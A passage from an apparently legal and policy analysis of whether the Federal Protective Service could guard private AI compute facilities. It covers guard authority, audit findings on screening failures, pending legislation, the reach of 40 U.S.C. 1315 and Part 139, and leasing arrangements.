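The Durango Herald reported that an earlier FPS director, L. Eric Patterson, said guards are not expected to pursue a shooter because state law limits what they may do. But he said a guard who is alone in a remote building with no police nearby would "more than likely take action". Some data centers are in remote places, where this exception could become the normal case. If FPS guarded one, it would be better to write the exception into the post orders than to leave each guard to decide during a shooting.

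The inspector general also found problems unrelated to state law. Between July 2019 and September 2023, FPS inspectors recorded deficiencies on 786 visits to guard posts. The inspector general examined the records of 258 of those visits and found that guards lacked knowledge of operational procedures in 218. A guard in Pittsburgh told a visitor to put a gun in the bushes before re-entering the building. Another guard failed to report a bomb threat to the FPS dispatch center. FPS also skipped the required follow-up inspection after 129 of the 258 visits.

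DHS objected that the deficient visits were less than one percent of all post visits in the period. The inspector general looked only at visits where an inspector had already found something wrong, so the 218 cases do not show that most guards do not know their procedures. But the objection does not explain why FPS skipped half of the follow-ups, and it does not affect what the law lets guards do. DHS agreed to improve the training and supervision behind its inspections by the end of 2025.

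### Attempts to give guards federal authority

At the time of the inspector general's report, FPS was working with the White House Office of Management and Budget on legislation to give contract guards limited firearm and arrest authority, but Section 1315 still gives them neither.

Representative Mike Ezell had already introduced a House bill with a similar aim, the *Federal Protective Service Reform Act of 2023*, in November 2023. It would have let the Secretary authorize contract guards to carry firearms. Armed guards could have detained people without a warrant for any federal offense committed in front of them, or for a federal felony on reasonable grounds. The person would have had to be in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it, and guards could have enforced only laws about the building, its grounds and the property there. The Attorney General would have had to approve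 the Secretary's guidelines.

Under the bill, a guard in either state could have held the man in the red coat on the witness's word until an officer arrived, as long as the shooting happened on the building's grounds. The bill did not cover deadly force, so the New York and Texas rules on its use would not have changed. It also did not require FPS to let guards leave their posts.

Ezell's bill by itself would have done little for a compute facility. The new powers would have applied only at buildings that GSA's Public Buildings Service owned, occupied or secured, so the facility would first have needed a connection to GSA. The bill would also have deleted the other-activities clause from the list of FPS officers' powers.

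The House referred the bill to committee on the day Ezell introduced it, and LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB6266* lists no later step. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. It is unclear whether the bill was connected to the FPS proposal. FPS was still drafting its proposal almost a year after Ezell introduced his bill, so FPS either wanted something different or did not expect the bill to pass.

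### How guards perform at the door

GAO investigators tested guards 27 times at 14 federal buildings by carrying in a bag that contained a prohibited item: a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. The guards found the item in 14 of the 27 tests. GAO had chosen offices that the public visits, such as Social Security offices, and rated 11 of the 14 buildings as high-risk. The sample was too small and too selective to give a national detection rate.

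FPS's own tests support this result. GAO reviewed 529 covert tests that FPS ran from fiscal year 2020 through 2023, dropped 41 with unusable records, and found that guards missed the item in about half of the remaining 488. FPS's tests also included guns and bomb components, according to *Examining the Effectiveness of the Federal Protective Service* (2024), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's staff memo for a July 2024 hearing. In an earlier round of tests that GAO reported in 2010, guards caught 18 of 53 items, so they may have improved, though the tests were not identical.

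FPS prefers to report how many prohibited items guards detect. They detected more than 750,000 over the same four years, and FPS director Kris Cline told the committee that more than 2,000 of the items stopped in the previous year were firearms. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these counts without knowing how many items got through.

The records do not show clearly why guards failed the tests. FPS gave "human factor" as the cause of more than 80 percent of failures, but GAO read the accompanying descriptions and found that some of these were due to faulty equipment or a skipped second search. The retraining was often poorly matched to the mistake. After missing a homemade bomb in a test, some guards took a course on screening sensitive areas of the body. FPS had let the security companies choose the training, but since August 2023 FPS officials have had to approve each company's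 plan.

Cline said standard screening training consists of 16 hours on X-ray machines and 8 hours on metal detectors. Guards at screening posts also get two hours of practice every 60 days. Trained guards are hard to keep because they often leave when another company wins a contract and offers a dollar more an hour.

A bag test measures whether a guard notices a hidden object. Responding to a gunman who has drawn his weapon depends on other things, such as speed, marksmanship and a quick radio call to the dispatch center, so a guard who misses a baton in a backpack may still react well to a man with a rifle. The tests do show that an attacker has a reasonable chance of getting a concealed weapon inside, and the guard's orders may then prevent the guard from following him.

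The public evidence on armed response consists mostly of individual incidents. In April 2022, a man with a knife assaulted a guard at a federal building in Augusta, Maine, and another guard shot him. That August, guards kept an armed man out of the FBI office in Cincinnati, and police from other agencies later killed him in a shootout. These incidents show that guards will defend an entrance, sometimes at great risk, but not how often they succeed, because officials chose the examples to illustrate the guards' work. Three guards have died in the line of duty since 2015.

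For a compute facility, the bag tests may be more relevant to theft than to an armed attack. A drive in an engineer's backpack, like a multi-purpose tool, is small and easy to miss among ordinary belongings. Neither GAO nor FPS reported testing guards on drives or on bags leaving a building. But if guards missed drives as often as they missed the test items, an insider would have about an even chance of getting one out on the first attempt.

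### The tracking system and the POST Act

FPS also has trouble confirming that a qualified guard is at each post. In 2018 it began using the Post Tracking System, which was supposed to check each guard's identity and training at sign-in and alert FPS immediately when a post was empty. In FPS's April 2022 test, the system failed 782 of 1,487 required tasks. By the end of fiscal year 2024, FPS had spent about $27 million on the system but still kept the official record on paper. When GAO asked who had been on duty during its covert tests, FPS could not identify the guards or their qualifications from the system. FPS said in January 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems, but it gave GAO no documents to support this.

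Tenants sometimes learned of a missing guard weeks later. Since fiscal year 2022, the Internal Revenue Service had closed 30 taxpayer assistance centers for a full day because no guard came, and Social Security offices had closed for part or all of a day 510 times. Cline told the committee that guards were at their posts for about 99.7 percent of scheduled hours. Both can be true because, with more than 6,000 posts, even a very small share of missed hours leaves many posts unguarded. Unlike these offices, a compute facility would usually have to keep running when a guard failed to appear.

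GAO made four recommendations, three on covert testing and one on whether to repair or replace the tracking system, and DHS agreed with all of them. Congress then took up the same problems in the *Personnel Oversight and Shift Tracking Act of 2025* (POST Act). The bill would give FPS a year to set standards for its test data, start quarterly reviews and require training that addresses the cause of each failure. It would also give FPS 180 days to decide whether to fix or replace the tracking system and to publish a plan for warning tenants about missing guards.

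The POST Act would not expand guards' legal authority. One clause states that nothing in the act makes a contractor's employee a federal employee, so the Secretary still could not designate guards under section 1315(b)(1). Like Ezell's bill, it covers only guards at buildings that GSA's Public Buildings Service owns, occupies or secures.

The House passed the bill 402 to 0 on 8 September 2025, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings* (2025). On 4 November, Senators John Curtis and Maggie Hassan introduced a nearly identical Senate bill, the *Personnel Oversight and Shift Tracking Act of 2025*. Both bills went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The House bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *POST Act of 2025*, and CongressDocket's *POST Act of 2025* listed no action on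 the Senate bill since its introduction. Either bill will expire if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

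## Which property counts as owned, occupied or secured by the government

FPS can send an officer or a contract guard to a building only if section 1315 covers it. The section covers property that the federal government owns, occupies or secures. The government does not own commercial data centers and usually has no staff in them, so the argument that the section covers them depends mostly on the word "secured". Congress added that word in 2002, used it once and did not define it.

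### Three words in the duty, two in the powers

Subsection (a) sets out what the Secretary of Homeland Security must protect. The later subsections provide the means of protection, and in the U.S. Code text each of them describes the property more narrowly than subsection (a) does.

| Provision | What it requires or allows | Property it covers |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The Secretary must protect the property and the people on it | "owned, occupied, or secured" |
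| (b)(1) | The Secretary may designate officers | "owned or occupied", and areas outside it as far as necessary |
| (b)(2)(E) | Officers may investigate offenses | "owned or occupied" |
| (c)(1) | The Secretary may issue rules of conduct | "owned or occupied" |
| (d)(1) | The Secretary may lend officers to another agency | "owned or occupied", and in that agency's charge or control |
| (e) | The Secretary may make agreements with states and cities | "owned or occupied" |

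"Owned" and "occupied" are fairly clear in ordinary cases. The government owns a building if it holds title, and it occupies one if an agency uses the space, usually as a tenant. How much of the building the agency must use is a question about leases.

"Secured" is harder to interpret because it could mean either "obtained" or "guarded". If it means "obtained", it might cover an office that an agency has rented but not yet moved into, which would add little to "owned" and "occupied". The "guarded" meaning matters more for privately owned compute facilities, since most people would call a private building with federal guards at the gate "secured".

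### The argument that "secured" adds private sites

Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, and "secured" would have none if it covered only property that the government already owns or occupies. The word also fits some places that the government neither owns nor occupies. Secret Service officers guard foreign embassies in Washington. Federal marshals who seize a warehouse in a fraud case may hold it for months before a court decides whether the government will own it.

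The history gives this argument some support. Congress added "secured" in the same rewrite that dropped the requirement that GSA control the property, and DHS describes the result as an expansion of its mission.

Subsection (a) also requires the Secretary to protect secured property, using the word "shall". It would be strange for Congress to impose that duty and withhold the police powers needed to carry it out. The arrest power in (b)(2) depends on an officer's "official duties", not on the type of property, so an officer sent by the Secretary to a secured site is arguably on official duty there. If that is right, FPS could arrest a thief in a private data center once the government had undertaken to guard it.

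### Why it probably adds no police powers

Subsection (b)(1) is a problem for this argument. It allows the Secretary to designate officers to protect property "owned or occupied" by the government, and those officers may work elsewhere only to the extent needed to protect that property. If the duty in (a) were enough to put an officer on official duty at any guarded site, the limit in (b)(1) would have no effect.

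Courts also presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes a word in one part of a statute and omits it from another, as the Supreme Court said in *Russello v. United States* (1983). Here Congress included "secured" once and omitted it five times, all in the same rewrite.

Under the narrower reading, the word "secured" still has an effect. DHS can protect a place without police powers by assessing its weaknesses, installing cameras or hiring contract guards, whose authority comes mainly from state law. Subsection (a) could require those measures at secured sites and leave arrests to other agencies. That arrangement would be lopsided, but it fits the text better than a reading that ignores the omissions. The section's official heading also describes the authority as being for the protection of "public property". A heading cannot override the text, but it can help clarify an unclear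 word.

Reading "secured" as "guarded" can also be circular. If the Secretary sent guards to a data center on Monday, the government would be securing the building by Tuesday. Section 1315 would then cover it, and the Secretary could cite that section as the authority for sending the guards. The Secretary could bring any building under federal protection this way, and a court is unlikely to accept a reading that lets the agency remove a limit by ignoring it for a day.

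The reading is no longer circular if the government needs a separate legal basis for securing a property before it counts as "secured." Marshals have one when they seize a warehouse under a warrant, and the Secret Service has its own statute for embassies. No comparable law seems to provide for federal guards at commercial data centers.

### The transfers clause

Subsection (a) requires the Secretary to protect the listed property only "to the extent provided for by transfers" under the Homeland Security Act. The most relevant transfer moved GSA's law enforcement and security functions to DHS. GSA had no general function of guarding private property for its owners, so it could not have transferred one to DHS.

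The government tends to leave this clause out. DHS quoted the duty without it when it proposed Part 139 and again when it adopted the rules. The Department of Justice also omitted it when defending those rules in Oregon, in its *Motion to Dismiss Complaint for Failure to State a Claim* (2026). The omission may not mean much, because nothing in the rulemaking or the lawsuit depended on the clause. But a company that relied on the shortened quotation would miss an important condition.

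One objection to a strict reading of the transfers clause is that it would restore the requirement of GSA control, which Congress deleted. FPS protects some buildings that GSA does not control. GSA's old power to lend officers to other agencies partly explains this, although it applied only when an agency asked.

The Act also moved other agencies into DHS, including the Secret Service and the Transportation Security Administration. "Secured" may therefore refer to places that the transferred agencies were already guarding under their own laws, such as embassies. This is perhaps the best reading, because it makes neither "secured" nor the transfers clause redundant. It does not cover a commercial data center, since none of those agencies was responsible for guarding one.

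The December 2024 act on FPS security recommendations also weighs against reading the 2002 law to cover a class of private sites. The act applies to GSA facilities under FPS protection and to other facilities that pay FPS fees. DHS's rules provide for charging those fees to federal agencies and do not mention private owners. The act defines only its own scope, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2002, but it suggests that Congress still thinks of FPS as a service for agencies.

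### How Part 139 defines federal property

DHS's rules of conduct, in the Code of Federal Regulations, define "Federal property" as any facility, grounds or other property that the federal government owns, occupies or secures and that DHS is responsible for protecting. The definition expressly includes vehicles, equipment and "any movable article".

The second condition matters because many agencies protect their own buildings. The Secretary of Veterans Affairs, for example, has separate authority to keep order on VA property. DHS said it would not impose Part 139 on agencies that do not buy security services from it. But if DHS decided to guard a private building, the second condition would add no further limit, because the same guards would arguably satisfy both conditions.

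Part 139 defines "Federal facility" separately, and a building can qualify in two ways. The first is that the government owns or leases all or part of it, and federal employees or contractor workers regularly use it for nonmilitary activities. The second is that a contractor acquires all or part of it "solely" to carry out a nonmilitary federal mission or function under an agency's direction. A warehouse that a company rents only to process passport applications for the State Department would probably qualify.

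DHS says it derived this definition from section 1315, but section 1315 does not mention contractors. A contractor's building that counts as a federal facility is federal property only if the government owns, occupies or secures it and DHS is responsible for protecting it.

The rules would work badly at a private site that the government only secured. Entrance screening is mandatory when the building's Facility Security Committee, or the senior official of its only federal agency, requires it. A private data center with no federal tenant has neither, so nobody could require screening there. The same officials must also post notice of the rules, and section 1315(c) itself requires the rules to be posted on the property.

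The owner would also face odd consequences. The ban on removing federal property without authority would apply to the company's own servers for as long as DHS guarded them. The company might welcome a federal rule that prohibits an engineer from walking out with a drive of model weights, but a technician hauling away a dead server might need someone's authority too. The rules make an exception for authorized normal use, but their definition of "damaging" includes impairing the use of secured property without the federal government's consent, so a company could need DHS's permission to knock down a wall in its own building.

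DHS probably did not intend the rule to reach private sites. Its examples of protected property outside GSA's control were buildings belonging to DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services, and it described federal grounds as land operated by GSA or another federal agency. The summary of the final rule refers to property "owned, operated or secured", which does not match the statute or the rule. DHS seems to have copied "secured" from subsection (a) without thinking about private sites. DHS's *Protection of Federal Property; Technical Amendment* (2026) left the definitions unchanged.

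### Whether the rules can reach property that is only secured

DHS issued Part 139 under subsection (c), which authorizes rules for property "owned or occupied" by the government. By their terms, the rules also cover "secured" property, and no public commenter asked DHS to explain the extra word.

The Department of Justice comes closest to an explanation. Its brief quotes the duty to protect property "owned, occupied, or secured" and then introduces the rulemaking power with "To this end". This implies that Congress gave DHS the rulemaking power to carry out the whole duty, including protecting secured property. That reasonably explains why the power exists, but not why Congress described the property differently for the duty and the power.

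Two protesters challenged the ban on loud or unusual noise outside a federal building in Eugene, Oregon, arguing that it was vague and violated their freedom of speech. Judge Ann Aiken blocked the ban on the city's sidewalks, according to Reason's *Court Blocks Federal Restriction on "Loud or Unusual Noise" on City Sidewalks* (2025). The meaning of "secured" was not in dispute, and the court did not need to define it because several agencies plainly occupy the building.

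Until 2024, DHS could have asked a court to defer to its reading under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give some weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. DHS adopted Part 139 more than 22 years after the 2002 rewrite and gave no reasons for this part of the regulation.

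In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and subsection (c) lets the Secretary prescribe "necessary" regulations, so a judge might respect DHS's opinion on whether a building needs a rule about drones. But "owned or occupied" determines which buildings the rules can cover, and courts now decide that kind of limit themselves. Breaking the rules is also a crime, and courts traditionally resolve serious doubts about a criminal provision in the defendant's favor.

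A court would therefore probably refuse to apply Part 139 at a site that the government only secures. It could dismiss the citation without striking down the definition. If FPS guarded a private data center on this basis, the company would still need state trespass law to deal with someone who refused to leave.

### A developer with some federal contracts

Suppose an AI company runs its models in its own data center and sells access to several agencies. The government does not own the building. It does not occupy the building either, even though agency data passes through the servers. If that counted as occupation, the government would also occupy the premises of every telephone company it uses. A contract may require the company to protect the data, but the company would then be providing the security, not the government.

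The word "solely" in Part 139 excludes a data center that also serves commercial customers. A separate hall that the company leased only to run models for the Internal Revenue Service would be a closer case, because the definition covers a building that a contractor acquires "in whole or in part". But the company would still have to be carrying out a federal function under the agency's direction, which describes a contractor doing the agency's own work better than a vendor selling it a service.

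The definition also requires a "nonmilitary" function, which excludes a hall dedicated to the Defense Department, even though military uses of AI may need the most protection. The contractor must also have "acquired" the space for the federal work, so a commercial hall that the company later converted might not count. A hall that met all these requirements would still have to be owned, occupied or secured by the government.

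The Energy Department has offered land at several of its sites for private AI data centers. The government owns the ground there even if a company owns the building, so at least the ground counts as "owned" under the statute, however "secured" is read. But the Energy Department has its own security forces, and DHS would not be responsible for the site unless the two departments arranged it.

### Who polices Delaney Hall

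A contractor-owned detention center fits these definitions much better than a commercial data center does. Delaney Hall in Newark, New Jersey, belongs to GEO Group, a private prison company that runs it for ICE. ICE had asked for a "contractor-owned/contractor-operated" facility. The 15-year contract is worth $1 billion and provides 1,000 beds, according to the ACLU of New Jersey.

GEO holds people at Delaney Hall for a federal agency, under that agency's direction, and immigration detention is a nonmilitary federal function. The building therefore looks very much like the contractor facility in Part 139. But GEO owned it before signing the contract, so it may not qualify if "acquired solely" refers to the reason for the original purchase. It probably does qualify if DHS looks only at the current use. Any part of the building that ICE staff use as offices might also count as occupied.

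In practice, several police forces have worked at Delaney Hall. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Sues GEO Group to Probe Delaney Hall Migrant Conditions* (2026) reported that federal, state and local officials had imposed curfews, set up barricaded protest zones and made arrests. ABC7 New York's *Clashes at Delaney Hall ICE detention center in Newark* (2026) reported that the police scaled back their presence in early June 2026 and ICE agents then clashed with protesters. *Undercover Cops Infiltrated Delaney Hall ICE Protest to Spy and Make Arrest* (Frances and Hurowitz, 2026) found that ICE agents made the initial arrest of a protester whom the Newark police later charged.

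Which law the federal officers relied on is unclear. They may not have needed section 1315, because an immigration statute, 8 U.S.C. 1357, lets immigration officers make arrests for some federal offenses while they are enforcing immigration law. The presence of ICE agents at the gate therefore does not show that DHS regards Delaney Hall as owned, occupied or secured by the government. The immigration statute would also be of little use at a data center, where there would be no immigration law to enforce.

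On 8 June the Newark police told officers not to handle calls about Delaney Hall and to notify a supervisor instead. The Justice Department told a federal court that this created a "zone of lawlessness" and left immigration staff to deal with security problems that local police would ordinarily handle, according to Save Jersey's *DOJ Tells Court* (2026), a conservative site's summary of the filing. The government was already suing Newark over its sanctuary policies, so it had a reason to stress the burden. Still, if a building used entirely for a federal function depends this much on the local police, a commercial data center would probably depend on them more.

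ICE has an office in a private business park in Williston, Vermont, in space leased to GSA (Valley News, 2026). Because of the lease, the government can say that it occupies the office without having to argue about contractors or the meaning of "secured". State and local police arrested 13 protesters there in July 2026 (VTDigger, 2026). Federal charges over sit-ins at the office followed in November. *Feds Target Vermont Protesters Under New Rule* (Tompkins, 2026) described the charges as coming under a new rule, probably Part 139.

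### Government-owned servers in a private hall

An agency could buy its own servers and keep them in a company's data center. The government would own those servers, and Part 139 expressly includes equipment and movable articles as property. FPS could protect them if the agency bought its services, regardless of the doubts about "secured".

It is less certain that Congress meant "property" to include a server. Section 1315 repeatedly refers to "persons on the property" and to areas "outside the property", which suggests a place with boundaries rather than a piece of equipment. But the pre-2002 text used "real property" to describe where plainclothes officers had their powers, and Congress dropped "real" in the rewrite. Subsection (a) also lists "property" separately from "buildings" and "grounds", so the word should include more than land and buildings. The case for including equipment seems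 stronger, and DHS's definition is probably valid for government-owned equipment.

But owning the servers does not turn the hall into federal property. If the agency's equipment filled one of the hall's five hundred cages, officers could protect that cage and use their off-property authority in the surrounding hall as far as necessary to protect it. They might have good reason to control the door to the hall, since anyone who came through it could reach the cage, but much less reason to search an engineer who had worked all day at the other end of the building.

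The company would get some incidental protection, and more as the government's share of the equipment grew. If the government owned nearly every server in the hall, guarding its property would be almost the same as guarding the hall. If an agency bought one server only as a pretext, that would justify guarding only that server.

Federal criminal law makes the same distinction. It would be a federal crime to smash one of the agency's servers, but normally not the company's identical server in the next rack.

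### A government-owned copy of model weights

Model weights are harder to classify because they are information. Part 139 covers the drive that holds them if the government owns the drive, since a drive is a movable article. Whether the government also owns the weights depends on the contract. Agencies that pay for software usually get a license to use it, and the company keeps the rights.

Courts have disagreed about whether information alone can be government property under the main federal theft statute, 18 U.S.C. 641. The Ninth Circuit limited the statute to physical things in *Chappell v. United States* (1959), while the Second Circuit applied it to confidential drug enforcement information in *United States v. Girard* (1979). Neither court was interpreting section 1315, but a lawyer arguing that model weights are federal property would face the same disagreement.

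Even if the government fully owned its copy of the model weights, FPS would have a duty to protect only that copy. Suppose an agency keeps the weights on a drive in a federal office and the developer keeps another copy in its data center. A thief could take the whole model from the developer without touching the government's drive, and would have reason to target whichever copy was less well guarded. Section 1315 would not extend FPS's authority to every place the model was stored.

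The government has a better argument for guarding a developer's copy of a model if the government owns the model outright and the model's value depends on secrecy. Theft of the developer's copy would then destroy much of that value, so guarding the copy might count as necessary to protect federal property. Most commercial models would not fit this description, because the developer owns them and sells access to the public.

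### Shares in the company

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and it could also take a stake in an AI developer. Subsection (a) might then seem to cover the developer's data centers, because it defines the federal government to include any "wholly owned or mixed-ownership corporation thereof".

Section 1315 does not define "mixed-ownership corporation", but 31 U.S.C. 9101 lists such corporations by name for the purposes of federal budgeting and auditing. Most are financial bodies that Congress created, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Home Loan Banks. Neither Intel nor any AI developer is on the list.

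A court would very likely use the statutory list, or at least require something close to it, even though section 1315 does not refer to the list. Someone could argue that the term has its everyday meaning and covers any company with both public and private shareholders. But under subsection (a) the Secretary "shall" protect the property it covers, so on that reading DHS would have had to start protecting Intel's American factories when the government bought its shares. The Treasury also held about 61 percent of General Motors after the 2009 bankruptcy, and nobody seems to have thought that FPS had to guard the assembly lines.

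Calling the company a government "instrumentality" would not be much easier. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to serve government goals, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An existing private company in which the government holds a minority stake has none of those features.

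The government does not own a company's buildings just because it owns shares in the company, even if it holds most of the stock. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule that a corporation's assets belong to the corporation, not to its shareholders.

If Congress created a federal AI corporation and added it to the list, the corporation's data centers would fall within the duty in (a). The administration could not get the same result by setting up or buying such a corporation on its own, because 31 U.S.C. 9102 allows an agency to establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a federal law specifically authorizes it.

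## Leasing as a route to protection of a private compute facility

Most private buildings under FPS protection have it because a federal agency leases space in them. Once the agency moves in, the government occupies that space, and section 1315 covers it no matter who owns the building. An AI developer could therefore get federal police onto its campus by renting part of it to an agency. It could also build on federal land, as the Energy Department and the Army have invited data center companies to do. The second arrangement covers more of the site, because the government owns all the land, including under the fence.

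### How an agency rents space

Agencies mostly rent through GSA, which controls 65 percent of federally leased space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The General Services Administration's Lease Acquisition Process* (2026). Some agencies have their own leasing powers. Others can ask GSA to delegate its power to them for up to 20 years under GSA's *Lease Delegations General Conditions* (2026).

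The process must start with an agency that needs space. *Lease agreements* (40 U.S.C. 585) lets GSA rent space "for the accommodation of a federal agency". *Authority to lease*, a section of GSA's acquisition manual, bars leases from binding the government for more than 20 years. The agency tells GSA how many people it must house and what kind of space they need. The two then spend about 25 weeks on a feasibility study, which sets the area where GSA will look and compares leasing with buying, building or staying in the current space.

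An agency that wants to use AI could have trouble justifying a lease, because it can usually buy computing as a service without renting space. It would need a reason to have its own data hall, such as sensitive work that it wants to run on hardware it controls.

GSA also needs congressional approval for leases with an expected annual rent above a threshold, which was $3.961 million in fiscal year 2026. GSA must submit a prospectus to one House and one Senate committee, and each must pass a resolution approving it. The prospectus includes a statement that no suitable space is available in federal buildings. According to the Congressional Research Service, approval takes 20 months on average from the regional office's first draft. Agencies that lease under their own statutes don't have to follow most of GSA's rules but may still need this approval under *41 C.F.R. § 102-73.50*.

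GSA must then look for competing offers. *Subpart 570.1* of the acquisition manual applies the government's general competition rules to leases unless the contracting officer can use simplified procedures. GSA advertises, tours the candidate buildings, negotiates and picks the acceptable offer that gives the government the lowest cost and best value. An agency therefore cannot simply name the developer it wants to protect, but it can ask for features that few buildings have, such as a very large power supply. Procurement law also allows exceptions, for example where only one source can meet the need, but the agency must justify them in writing.

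### The security assessment and the committee

The Interagency Security Committee, a body of federal agencies, writes the security standards for nonmilitary federal buildings, including leased space. A security specialist, often from FPS, assesses the threats to a leased space, helps rate it on a five-level scale and recommends countermeasures such as cameras, stronger doors or guards.

The Interagency Security Committee's *Best Practices for Working with Lessors* (2014) warns agencies that they can require of a landlord only what is in the lease, and that landlords are much more flexible before they sign. But GAO found in 2010 that FPS generally did not assess spaces under 10,000 square feet before GSA leased them, and these made up most of GSA's leases.

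The Facility Security Committee then decides which countermeasures to adopt and which risks to accept. It includes the federal tenants, the security organization, and the federal agency that owns or leases the space. The landlord is not a member, although the Interagency Security Committee encourages agencies to invite landlords to meetings. A building needs such a committee only if it has two or more federal tenants with authority over funding. If the building has only one federal tenant, that agency's senior official would normally decide.

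A developer that rented out a hall to get federal guards would therefore have no vote on whether guards were posted. The agency might decide, given the cost, that a locked door and a camera were enough, and accept the remaining risk. It could also change that decision at a later assessment, which the standards call for at least every three years at the higher security levels and every five at the lower ones.

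DHS security experts usually join the final inspection before the agency moves in. The space is then federal property that FPS can protect, at the level of security the agency has agreed to pay for.

### What the landlord keeps

An agency controls only the space it has rented. The landlord controls the lobbies, corridors, stairwells and loading docks that tenants share, and normally the outer perimeter too. If the lease doesn't cover guards in the lobby, the landlord can refuse them.

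Other tenants may have rights that conflict with federal security. If a company's lease guarantees its visitors unrestricted access, a landlord who let FPS screen everyone at the front door would break that lease. Many federal leases let the government add temporary security measures during a threat, but the Interagency Security Committee points out that some tenants can end their leases if the landlord alters the building in certain ways. A cloud customer paying for half a data center might have such a clause, and the developer would not want to risk losing that customer.

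The usual compromise is to treat the rented suite as a separate facility whose perimeter is the suite's walls. The agency then screens visitors at its own door and imposes no security measures in the lobby. If someone attacks a federal employee in the lobby, FPS officers can still respond under their off-property authority.

When an agency leases space in a data center, securing the machinery outside that space may matter more than securing the lobby, because the agency's servers would stop if someone shut down a cooling plant or cut a power line at the other end of the campus. The General Services Administration's *Security Requirements (FSL Level IV)* (2022), a set of lease terms for space at the second-highest security level, covers generators, air handlers, electrical feeds and telecom closets that may be outside the government's space. An agency could insist on such terms in a data center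 lease, and they would improve security for the whole campus, since the data halls often share this equipment. But the landlord, not FPS, would have to provide that security.

Under a federal lease, the government can also require fingerprints and background questionnaires from building workers who have routine access to its space for more than six months. At a compute facility, this would screen the technicians who service the agency's hall, some of whom probably service the developer's halls as well. This screening might do more to prevent insider theft than an armed guard would.

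### The immigration building in Portland

The Portland building that strained FPS in 2025 is privately owned. The General Services Administration's *Lease Amendment No. 9* (2013) lists the landlord as Stuart Lindquist, doing business as Lindquist Homes. The government rents 54,618 square feet on four floors, with 102 secured parking spaces and four surface spaces. The term runs the full 20 years, from 27 September 2013 to 26 September 2033. By February 2014 the landlord was 4310 Building LLC, according to the agency's *Lease Amendment No. 12* (2014). In September 2026 the City of Portland's *Land use violation at the ICE facility* still described the building's owner as separate from the federal tenants.

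The government seems to rent the entire Portland building. The General Services Administration's *Supplemental Agreement No. 1* makes the government responsible for 100 percent of the building's property taxes, which would be odd if there were other tenants. FPS therefore does not have to deal with shared lobbies there, and because the lease includes the parking spaces, it does not need off-property authority to protect the cars in them. FPS still struggled to hold the building, even though this is the easiest kind of leased building to protect.

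When the term began in 2013, 14,865 square feet, or 27 percent of the space the government rented, was vacant, and the landlord reduced the operating charges until a federal tenant moved in. Whether the government "occupied" those rooms is open to argument. A court would probably say that it did, since the government held the keys and nobody else could use the rooms, and it would be strange if FPS could protect a federal office but not an empty room inside it. But an agency that rented a hall on someone else's campus would have a weaker claim to occupy it if the hall were empty than if staff worked there.

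The amendments also give an idea of what security changes cost once a lease exists. By early 2014 the government had approved about $4.9 million of work beyond the allowance in the lease, including a site entrance, changes to the garage for the agency's vehicles and two sets of security work.

A lease leaves the owner subject to local law. When Portland approved the building's use in 2011, it barred the federal tenants from holding detainees for more than 12 hours. In September 2025 the city issued a violation notice after finding 25 breaches in ten months, and a city hearings officer upheld the notice in July 2026. A state court has meanwhile blocked further enforcement. Data centers also need local approvals, which often set conditions on noise or backup generators. An agency's lease of one hall would not free the developer from those conditions.

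FPS protection also lasts only as long as the government stays. In October 2025, Portland's mayor said he was open to buying the building ICE leases there or taking over the lease. A city spokesperson said the city would want ICE out, according to *Portland weighs taking over lease at ICE facility* (Brynelson and Haas, 2025). A buyer normally has to honor an existing lease, so a sale alone would not have removed ICE before 2033. But once ICE left, FPS would have had no reason to guard the building. A developer that relied on an agency's lease would risk losing FPS protection at every renewal.

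### Four percent of a campus

Suppose a developer has a campus with 500,000 square feet of floor space on land it owns. A civilian agency rents one 20,000-square-foot hall, 4 percent of the space, and puts its own servers and a few staff there. The developer keeps its model weights in the hall next door, and a fence surrounds the whole campus.

The lease itself might not need approval from the congressional committees. Rent on 20,000 square feet would reach the 2026 threshold only at about $198 per square foot a year, and the Portland building's rent started at about $39. But data center landlords often charge for electrical capacity instead of floor area, so a hall full of AI servers could cost far more to lease than an office of the same size.

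FPS's powers would be different in each part of the campus.

| | Agency's hall | Hall with the model weights | Outer fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an armed attack | Yes | Yes, if it endangers the agency's hall or the people there, or in pursuit | Yes, if the attackers may be heading for the agency's hall |
| Keep a permanent post | Yes | Very unlikely | Only if the agency's hall cannot be protected without it |
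| Investigate afterwards | Yes | Only an offense against the agency's hall, its equipment or its people | Only if the breach was part of such an offense |

FPS can use all its usual tools in the agency's hall. It can station contract guards at the door, send officers to patrol, and enforce Part 139 once the agency has posted the rules.

Suppose armed men come only for the model weights and ignore the agency, but officers in the agency's hall hear shots through the wall. The officers can reasonably treat this as a danger to the people they protect, because bullets or fire could reach the agency's hall and the attackers may enter it next. The two halls may also share a cooling system. FPS could therefore respond to almost any violent attack on the hall next door, though it would find it harder to justify the same response at a hall half a mile away. Once the danger to the agency had passed,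 the officers would have to hand the scene over to the local police or the FBI.

Most thefts of model weights would be quieter. An engineer copying the weights onto a drive, or a hacker taking them over the network, would not affect the agency's hall, and FPS officers would probably not know about it. As with the Social Security office next door, the officers could not check bags at the developer's door.

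The outer fence is the hardest part of the campus to classify. An intruder who climbs it could be heading for any hall, so officers may respond to an alarm there before they know which hall is the target. The agency could argue that it needs a permanent post at the main gate because the gate is its first line of defense and a truck bomb has to be stopped well short of the building.

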